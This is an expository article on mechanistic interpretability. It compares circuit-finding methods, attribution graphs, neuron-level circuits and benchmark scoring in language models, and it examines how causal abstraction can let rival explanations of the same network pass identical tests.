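Researchers usually look for the circuit that explains why a model's output differs between two prompts. For subject-verb agreement, they might pair "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have", with "The secretary near the cars", which needs "has". They measure the behaviour as the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". A circuit found this way can explain why the model predicts a plural verb, but it leaves out the computation that both prompts share, including whatever makes the model predict a verb at all.

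### Searching by patching and by gradients

The most direct search patches one node at a time from the second prompt into the first and records how far the logit difference falls. This takes a separate run for each node on each pair of prompts. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, needed 97 minutes to patch all the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on their slowest task. The model has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons, so patching every neuron at the same rate would take about a month.

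Another search method, ACDC, starts from the full graph and removes edges. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit, ACDC discards an edge if the task score without it stays within a set tolerance of the full model's score. The remaining edges form the circuit.

Attribution methods save time by estimating the effect of patching from a gradient, which gives the slope of the score with respect to every node in a single backward pass:

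estimated effect of node v = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where x and x′ are the two prompts and m is the score. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, applies this estimate to edges.

The estimate fails where the slope changes. Suppose the score equals v until v reaches 1, then stays at 1, and that v is 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Replacing the first value with the second would lower the score from 1 to 0, but the slope at v = 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the slope along the path between the two prompts. The average slope is 0.5 and v falls by 2, which gives the correct drop of 1. EAP-IG applies this method to edges, which requires several backward passes.

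Even the improved estimate, EAP-IG, can do much worse than a slow search like ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the methods on one task, using models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges kept 2 to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful. The size of a published circuit therefore depends partly on the method used to find it.

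### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers often refine the faithfulness ratio by subtracting the score of a fully ablated model. They pair it with completeness, which they measure by ablating the circuit itself:

Faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

Completeness = (m(rest alone) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

Suppose the average logit difference between the right and wrong verbs is 4.0 in the full model and 0.5 when every node is ablated. It is 3.65 when only the circuit is intact and 0.85 when only the rest of the model is intact.

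Faithfulness = (3.65 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9

Completeness = (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour survives without the circuit, which is 10% here, so despite the name, a lower score means a more complete circuit. Subtracting the fully ablated score ensures that an empty circuit gets a faithfulness of 0. A plain ratio would give it 0.5 / 4.0, or 0.125.

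Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Some components make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that omits them may have a larger logit difference than the full model. If the circuit alone had a logit difference of 7.5, its faithfulness would be 2. Although this would be a good result for improving the model's grammar, the circuit would be a poor explanation of the model's behaviour.

Neither score measures whether the descriptions of a circuit's parts are correct. A circuit of 200 neurons would have the same faithfulness even if every neuron were labelled wrongly.

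### Attention heads that identify a name

For years, the standard example of a circuit was one Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model predicts "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object.

Wang and colleagues explained the behaviour in terms of attention heads. Some heads, with help from induction heads, detect that "John" occurs twice. Others move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Those later heads, called name movers, attend to the other name and copy it to the output. This explains more than a list of important heads would, because it describes what each group does and how the groups together produce the answer.

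The same circuit shows how patching one part at a time can mislead. GPT-2 has backup name movers that take over when the usual ones are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to a philosophical puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so a simple comparison of the outcomes with and without her throw would show no difference.

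When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each group by itself, the name movers had an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, which made the backups look about five times as important. The researchers then repeated the test while holding various later heads at their original values, so that these heads could not compensate. The effect of the name movers rose to 1.16, while that of the backups fell to 0.60. But holding later heads fixed does not always help. When the researchers built it into their search method and fixed every eligible head, the resulting circuits scored worse on GPT-2 and Llama, and improved on only one of three measures on Qwen3.

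Attention heads suit this task because the model only needs to copy the answer from the prompt. In the Dallas example, neither "Texas" nor "Austin" appears in the prompt, so explaining the answer requires parts that can represent a state or a capital. A diagram of whole heads and layers would show only where the relevant computation happens.

### How an attribution graph is built

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use learned features as their parts. Lindsey and colleagues applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, choosing learned features because they considered neurons too polysemantic.

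The features come from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. It does this with a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

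Substituting these features for the neurons produces a replacement model. Its activations differ somewhat from Claude's, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes that make up the difference. They also copy the attention patterns from Claude's run on that prompt and hold them fixed. The corrected model matches Claude on that prompt, but another prompt needs new error nodes and attention patterns.

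Holding these things fixed makes the edges easy to calculate. The path from one feature's output to a later feature's input is now linear (once the normalisation factors are fixed too), so the later feature's input is a sum with one term for each earlier node:

edge from s to t = activation of s × fixed weight from s to t

The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove nodes and edges that contribute little, then group features with related meanings by hand.

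### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a second group, which makes the names of capitals more likely. The Texas features and this second group together promote "Austin", partly through features specific to saying "Austin". A direct edge also connects Dallas to the features for saying "Austin", so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

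The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features in Claude itself. They suppressed a group by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital but left the Texas features about the same. When the researchers suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

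The most persuasive test used a second prompt, about Oakland, to find the features for California. The researchers then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. Unlike faithfulness, the result also tests whether the features are labelled correctly, because features that did not represent a state would not be expected to produce its capital. Replacing Texas with something other than an American state also worked, but in some cases it required a stronger intervention.

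Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured any of these effects, so they could not adjust the story to the results. Some of the agreement is automatic, however, because their procedure holds features at set values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that changes before that layer match the direct effects in the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Pushing features below zero is also a stronger intervention than removing them. It shows that the Texas features can control the answer, but it doesn't measure how much of the ordinary answer comes through them rather than through the shortcut.

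### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, so it will probably fail for a user who wants to explain a particular puzzling output. They published the successes, which they call a biased sample.

The error nodes are one source of failure, since nobody can interpret them. If an important step passes through an error node, the graph shows that something is missing but not what it is. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". For indirect object identification, where most of the task is choosing which name to attend to, the graph would leave out the central step.

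A path with several steps may also exist only in the replacement model. The transcoder learns to give the right outputs, and it could do so through intermediate steps that Claude does not take. Lindsey and colleagues call this mechanistic unfaithfulness.

Their work on poetry shows why a missing feature is hard to interpret. Asked to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing them and activating a feature for "green" changed the final word, but only when done at the line break. They found such planning features in about half the poems they looked at. For the other half, the graph can't show whether the model didn't plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

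### Testing neurons against learned features

Neurons avoid some of these problems because they are part of the model, so using them requires no second network and leaves no reconstruction error. The usual objection was that a circuit would need too many neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper by researchers at Transluce and Stanford, tested this objection on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

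The test uses four kinds of sentence.

| Where the subject is | First prompt and verb | Second prompt and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the verb | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Before a phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Before a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |

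For each kind, the researchers used 300 pairs of prompts to score the nodes and 40 other pairs to test the circuit. They took the highest-scoring nodes, replaced all the others with their average values, and measured faithfulness and completeness at a range of circuit sizes.

They first scored the nodes with integrated gradients. At equal faithfulness, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. The activations are the neurons, and the outputs are the 4,096 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream after its final matrix. In earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoder features, the "neurons" were actually MLP outputs, which made neurons look much worse than they are.

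The difference arises because a neuron's output vector usually has nonzero values in all 4,096 dimensions. If one neuron signals that the subject is plural, a circuit of activations can keep this signal with a single node, but a circuit of outputs has to keep a large share of the dimensions. The paper also points out that the nonlinear function singles out the individual activations, while nothing similar singles out the dimensions of the output.

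With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. The researchers closed this gap with a different attribution method, RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current prompt. For example, it treats the attention weights as constants. It then scores each node by multiplying the change in the node's value by the gradient in this simplified model. The researchers used the simplified model only to compute the scores, and tested the circuit in the original model.

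RelP needs a correction for gated neurons, which multiply two quantities that both depend on the stream. If the quantities are 3 and 2, their product is 6. Multiplying each quantity by its gradient gives 3 × 2 for the first and 2 × 3 for the second, for a total of 12. RelP halves both, so the credit adds up to the actual value of 6. Without the halving, the credit for a path would double every time it went through an MLP.

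With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP took one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. Neurons now did about as well as sparse autoencoder features at the same circuit size. The results for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters were similar.

Many of the neurons are in the layers where one would expect them. In the sentences about secretaries, the neurons that track the noun's number are mostly in the middle layers, and those that track the form of the upcoming verb are in the final layers.

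The connections are much less compact than the list of neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. A person could read 200 labels in an afternoon, but not a diagram with 100,000 arrows. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily, and that the field needs better descriptions of neurons and a principled way to group them.

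### The Dallas question in neurons

The same paper repeated the Dallas experiment with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It used a set of 50 questions about state capitals, and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the model's top five answers. On the Dallas question this left 257 neurons. From these the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful automated descriptions, which fell into six groups:

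- Dallas (2 neurons)
- the idea of a state (6)
- Texas (2)
- the idea of a capital (6)
- saying a capital (4)
- saying "Austin" (3)

These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, although the model and the kind of part are different. To test them, the researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling each group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state.

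One neuron in the group for saying a capital affected the answers to many questions besides the Dallas one. Scaling its activation up or down changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

The agreement with Lindsey and colleagues is good evidence that neurons can reveal the steps of a calculation. It is weaker evidence that the 23 neurons are the whole circuit, because the researchers picked them from 257 for having descriptions that made sense. They also knew from the earlier work which groups to look for, and they chose the multiplier for each group. Some labels are imprecise. According to its description, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words that end in "un".

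### Why 200 neurons may not be enough elsewhere

The 200-neuron figure comes from four rigid sentence patterns. The 40 test pairs put new words in the same patterns, so a high score shows that the circuit works for other nouns and verbs in those positions, but not that these neurons handle agreement in a question, a list or a long legal sentence.

The choice of ablation matters at least as much. The main tests replace a neuron's activation with its average over the task's own prompts. Nearly all of those prompts have the same structure, so the average still carries most of what they share, such as being in English and having a verb next. The circuit has to supply only what varies between prompts. This is probably the main reason 200 neurons are enough here, when the same kind of model needs tens or hundreds of thousands to predict ordinary text. Other tests replaced activations with zero,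 on circuits found without paired prompts. Activations still gave the smallest circuits, so the ranking of the parts seems fairly reliable even if the number 200 is not.

Other work suggests that a small difference in faithfulness is a poor basis for choosing between two circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined the indirect object identification circuit and two others, and found that small, reasonable changes to the ablation method often changed the scores significantly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of same-sized circuits found by the same search method. In 13 to 24% of the pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on new inputs. Faithfulness is still informative, since guessing would be wrong half the time.

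The result for learned features also depends on the dictionary, which is the particular set of features that was trained. The Llama comparison used one public collection of sparse autoencoders. A better collection might give smaller circuits, though on Gemma 2 the number of features in the dictionary made little difference. The test also treated the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a node and included it in the circuit if its score was high enough. This makes learned features look more faithful than they would by themselves, because some of the measured faithfulness comes from the error, which nobody can interpret.

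The comparison did not include cross-layer transcoders, the kind of dictionary used to build the attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude, whose weights are private, so outsiders cannot check whether its neurons would have produced equally clear graphs. Neurons have matched sparse autoencoders on a grammatical task and reproduced one well-known result from transcoders, but no one has directly compared neurons and transcoders on the same model and prompts.

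### Current rankings on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, has compared search methods since 2025. Its circuit track covers four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, and includes indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Entrants submit a ranking of parts or a series of circuits, and MIB measures faithfulness at sizes from 0.1% of the model upwards. It summarises the results in two ways:

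CPR = area under the faithfulness curve

CMD = area between the faithfulness curve and 1

Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. If a series of circuits matched the full model at every size, its CPR would be 1 and its CMD 0. If its faithfulness were 2 at every size, its CPR would rise to 2, but its CMD would be 1, the same as for circuits that did nothing. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) recommends CPR for finding parts that help the model perform well and CMD for explaining what the model does.

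Different methods won on the two measures in that 2025 contest. One that averages the scores of several other methods had the strongest CPR results. Another did especially well on CMD by discarding edges whose effect changed direction from one sample of the data to the next.

Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), introduced in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), led the official board in September 2026 with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. (Aryaman Arora also co-led the study of neurons and agreement.) MAttr learns a score for every part through training. At each step it picks a circuit size at random, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring parts, moves the others towards their values on the second prompt, and adjusts the scores to bring back the original answer. Because the circuit size varies during training, one run yields circuits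 of every size.

A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits favour the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model does. They produce the answer well but are not close copies of the model. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of CPR and also note that large circuits dominate the measure, because it gives equal weight to equal ranges of size. Even a random ranking earns about 0.25 from circuits that contain at least half the model.

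Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored MAttr's published circuits on MIB's public test questions and found that most of its lead in CPR came from overshooting the full model. Their own method, JuntaLearner, did far better on CMD, where lower is better. Their totals for twelve combinations of model and task average about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. Random circuits scored about 0.7 in the 2025 contest, though on different test questions, so MAttr may be worse than chance on CMD even though it leads the official board.

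They also compared methods on attention heads in three models and five tasks, and tested the effect of removing the circuit. "Removal" in the table is the share of the behaviour that disappears, or 1 minus completeness. "Specificity" subtracts the average damage to other tasks. All the scores give extra weight to small circuits, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Faithfulness | Removal | Specificity |
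|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, standard settings | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Each new method does best at what its training rewards. MAttr learns by patching everything outside the circuit, which is how faithfulness is measured, and JuntaLearner learns by patching the circuit itself. But plain patching, the oldest method in the table, almost ties with JuntaLearner on all three scores. The main drawback of plain patching is time. On Llama, it took 97 minutes on the task that JuntaLearner finished in about 15.

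RelP's advantage on neurons does not carry over to the larger parts in MIB, where its average CMD on Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as ordinary EAP's. The choice between nodes and edges mattered much more. The gradient estimate behind EAP had an average CMD of 0.08 when it selected edges and 0.45 when it selected whole heads and MLPs. MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so a method that must select whole nodes uses up its allowance on connections the task doesn't need.

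The official board has no category for neurons or learned features. Arora and colleagues added both in an extended version of the benchmark, where MAttr had the highest CPR for every kind of part. They found that the weaker gradient methods rank attention heads much as MAttr does but rank MLPs differently. The choice of search method therefore probably matters more for circuits built from MLPs than for circuits of attention heads like the one in GPT-2.

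## Can two different explanations of the same model both pass the tests?

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento", as their account of the Dallas circuit implied. The result supports their account, but an account with different steps might imply the same answer. To find out how often rival accounts pass the same tests, researchers need an exact definition of when a network carries out a proposed series of steps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give one in *Causal Abstraction*.

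### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction compares two models of the same behaviour. The low-level model is the network itself, and the high-level model is a short algorithm whose variables mean something to a person, such as "the state that contains the city". An alignment assigns each high-level variable its own group of neurons and a function that converts the group's activations into a value of the variable, such as "Texas". The groups can't overlap, but they don't have to include every neuron. The alignment is needed because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, two models can agree under corresponding interventions without that agreement determining where in the network each variable is.

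The test is an interchange intervention. A researcher picks a base input and a source input, runs the algorithm on the source, and records the value of one variable. They then run the algorithm on the base with that variable set to the recorded value. They do the same in the network with the matching group of neurons, which is a form of activation patching. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention the alignment covers,

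translation of (network after the intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

Real networks rarely fit perfectly, so researchers usually report a score:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with matching outputs / swaps tried

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score is how often the algorithm and the network give the same output. Geiger and colleagues treat a behavioural description as an algorithm that has inputs and outputs but nothing in between, so no internal swap can refute it.

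### Two accounts of one small network

Take a network with three inputs, a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1. It computes

x = a AND b

y = b AND c

output = x AND y

so the output is 1 only if all three inputs are 1. Here are two accounts of how it works:

- Left-first: it computes P = a AND b, then P AND c. The value of P is at x.
- Right-first: it computes Q = b AND c, then a AND Q. The value of Q is at y.

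Both accounts give the right output on all eight inputs. Suppose a researcher tests them with swaps, using only inputs with b = 1. Then x always equals a, and y always equals c. When the researcher copies x from the source, the network outputs (source's a) AND (base's c), as the left-first account predicts. When they copy y, it outputs (base's a) AND (source's c), as the right-first account predicts. The four inputs with b = 1 make 16 pairs of base and source, and both accounts pass on all of them.

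The accounts fail once the base can have b = 0. In this table, the base is a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, and all three source inputs are 1.

| Account | Swap | Prediction | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-first | P, at x, becomes 1 | 1 AND 1 = 1 | x = 1 and y = 0, so it outputs 0 |
| Right-first | Q, at y, becomes 1 | 1 AND 1 = 1 | x = 0 and y = 1, so it outputs 0 |

In the left-first account, b affects the output only through P, but in the network b also affects it through y. The right-first account similarly leaves out the path through x. An account that includes both x and y passes every swap.

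Real test sets often hold something fixed in the way this one fixes b, as the rigid sentence patterns for subject-verb agreement did.

Even when the test includes inputs with b = 0, each account fails on only four of the 64 pairs made from the eight inputs, so both score 94%. If b were 0 in only a tenth of the inputs, both would score about 98%. A researcher who accepted anything above 90% would accept two incompatible accounts. Geiger and colleagues leave the cut-off and the choice of interventions to the user, because some uses require a perfect fit on certain inputs and others can tolerate errors. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which swaps the researchers tried.

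### Variables spread over several neurons

In this example, each variable has its own neuron, but a network can also spread a variable over several. Suppose two neurons have the activations u − v and u + v. Changing either neuron alone changes both u and v. To swap only u, a researcher converts the activations to u and v, replaces u, and converts back. If u = 1 and v = 2, the activations are −1 and 3. Copying u = 5 from the source changes them to 3 and 7 and leaves v at 2. The conversion rotates the axes by 45 degrees and changes their scale.

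Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns a rotation like this by gradient descent. It starts from a proposed algorithm and adjusts the rotation until swaps in the network give the outputs the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues describe its use on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. Whether the network worked this way could not be seen from its weights. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a search for groups of neurons that matched the algorithm failed, but the algorithm fitted once a rotation was applied.

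This flexibility makes passing the test weaker evidence, because DAS trains the mapping to pass. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on inputs they didn't use to train the mapping.

### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check an enormous number of explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), and another is (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

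They first tried every possible circuit, removing the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that passed the interchange test. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fit the network in 159 different ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that more than one alignment can connect the same pair of models.

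Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has little effect. XOR also has just four distinct inputs (apart from some added noise), so an explanation has few chances to fail. But the circuit search considered only gates located at a single neuron, so it missed some explanations. And the basic problem remains that two different algorithms passed perfectly.

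It is hard to say how much of this applies to language models, which are far larger than these networks but also have far more to do. Larger networks had more explanations, but networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates, presumably because they had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also tested a slightly more realistic network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be joined to the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

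### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

DAS allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly under interchange interventions, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can
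- every layer keeps all the information about the input
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order
- the network solves the task.

The second and third conditions suggest why the result holds. If a layer still contains the whole input, a complicated enough mapping can calculate any variable from it. And if every output has a state that leads to it, the mapping can turn the swapped variables into a state that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. An explanation can therefore pass the test because the mapping does the calculation it attributes to the network.

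Sutter and colleagues showed this on indirect object identification, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the person giving something was named first or second. Their mapping was a small reversible neural network. This mapping made the algorithm fit models with random weights perfectly at every size, even though an untrained model can't identify indirect objects. When they used a rotation instead, the fit improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance.

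The theorem proves that a mapping exists, not that anyone can find it or that it will work on new inputs. In a separate experiment on a small network, one algorithm stayed near 50% accuracy even with the nonlinear mapping, probably because the mapping was too small. Accuracy was low on indirect object identification when the test prompts used names absent from the mapping's training data. The mapping had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to read the variable.

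### Are simple mappings enough?

An obvious remedy is to allow only rotations, or at least only linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think that the network represents the relevant features linearly. But this restriction may hide real mechanisms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. They store each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length, and a rotation can't separate the two.

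Linear mappings can also find mechanisms that don't exist. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a grammar rule that gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but they found a linear mapping for a one-billion-parameter Pythia model under which swapping a supposed gender variable switched the verb between singular and plural. They call such a variable a parasite feature.

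A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model stores gender as g, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and nothing that affects the verb uses g. It stores number as n and writes a plural verb when n is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 for both. A linear mapping can define two new variables:

p = g

q = n − 2g

For "man", p = −1 and q = 1. If we copy p = 1 from "woman" and hold q at 1, converting back gives n = q + 2p = 3, so the model writes a plural verb. The mapping has connected two directions that the model keeps separate. A pure rotation can connect them too, but it can't stretch the change, so in this example it can raise n only to 0. In the real experiment, rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect on the verb.

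A researcher would never propose the gender rule, so this parasite is harmless. The second case is more worrying because the proposed mechanism is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might do so by computing whether to carry a one. One test is to take 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and copy in the carry variable from 18 + 11, which doesn't. If the model uses this variable, its answer should drop from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible linear mapping found one.

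However, the model hardly seems to use the two dimensions the mapping found. When the researchers removed them, accuracy was still 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% when they removed two random dimensions. Other components may have compensated for the loss, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

They also moved prompts to many points in the same two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, prompts with singular subjects were already in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects were in the plural region. For the parasites, the direction that separated the two kinds of prompt was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

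Some researchers don't consider results of this kind a failure. In an earlier dispute about similar "interpretability illusions", Wu and colleagues argued that an intervention can be legitimate even if it uses directions that later layers ignore. Méloux and colleagues point out that this defence rested partly on the method's ability to predict and control behaviour. By that standard the carry variable succeeds, because it gives control over the tens digit, even though it is a poor explanation of how Llama adds.

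### What counts as a new input?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* places the 2025 theorem in an older debate. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we are free to choose how physical states correspond to the steps of a program, almost any object can count as running almost any program. The paper allows that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping fits, but denies that every such fact is a good explanation.

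Its reason is that we almost never want to explain only the inputs we have already seen. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, they should also manage pairs of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. An account of a network should extend to new objects in the same way. A mapping that relies on quantities that play no part in how the network works is unlikely to do so. The failure on unfamiliar names is an example.

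But testing on new inputs helps only if the rival accounts make different predictions about them. The parasite features worked on sentences and sums that the researchers had held back from training, because these were the same kind of example and the same accidental connection still worked. Likewise, no number of extra inputs with b = 1 would refute the left-first account. It is better to look for inputs where the predictions differ, but someone has to think of the rival account first. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test.

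### Do explanations at different levels compete?

Many philosophers of science are pluralists about explanation, meaning they think several explanations of one phenomenon can all be true because they answer different questions or leave out different details. Méloux and colleagues accept this and count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way but differ in the algorithm or its location. By this standard, the left-first and right-first accounts are incompatible with each other, but both are compatible with an n-gram rule.

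Causal abstraction defines this compatibility precisely. Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment can be broken down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging groups of variables, and merging values of a variable. If the result passes every matching intervention, it is a true but less detailed description. The rule "output 1 only if all the inputs are 1", the account with x and y, and a complete list of weights can all be true of the three-input network.

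Some true descriptions are better explanations than others. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, citing the crimson as the cause is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Yablo requires a cause to be proportional to its effect. If Claude would also answer "Austin" when "Houston" replaces "Dallas", then "the prompt named a city in Texas" is a better explanation than "the prompt named Dallas". But if Claude answers "Austin" only for the largest Texan cities, "a city in Texas" is too broad.

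Philosophers also disagree about whether a regularity can explain anything. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner distinguish covering-law explanations, which present an event as an instance of a regularity, from mechanistic ones, which describe the parts that produce it and how they are organised. An n-gram rule offers at most a covering-law explanation. They prefer mechanistic explanations, partly because these show where to intervene. They also warn against the "re-description fallacy" of thinking that calling a model a next-token predictor, or a series of matrix multiplications, settles what causes its behaviour.

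Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are less pluralist. They hold that each network contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned. They call an account faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, which is stricter than matching its outputs. On this view, two rival algorithms can't both be right, even if no experiment has yet separated them. It is less clear how to apply this standard, because comparing a step such as "the state is Texas" with a list of activations requires a mapping between them, and researchers disagree about which mappings to allow.

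### Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

Simplicity is the most familiar criterion for choosing between explanations. It has to apply to the mapping as well as the algorithm, or a researcher could make any algorithm look simple by moving the complexity into the mapping. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a mapping's complexity against its accuracy, and they note that researchers never settled this question for probes either. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than a completely different one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a good explanation as a kind of compression, but they add that a zip file is also compressed and doesn't help anyone understand its contents.

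A simple account may sometimes be worth choosing over one that fits better. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a hypothetical network that compares pairs of objects correctly except on one input. An algorithm that includes the exception would fit the network perfectly, but a simpler one without it lets us describe the exception as an error and may predict new cases better. The paper cites evidence that networks tend to learn compact solutions and that general methods can gradually replace memorised answers during training. This evidence is a reason to try simple accounts first, but models do memorise some things, and a simple account of a memorised list will be wrong.

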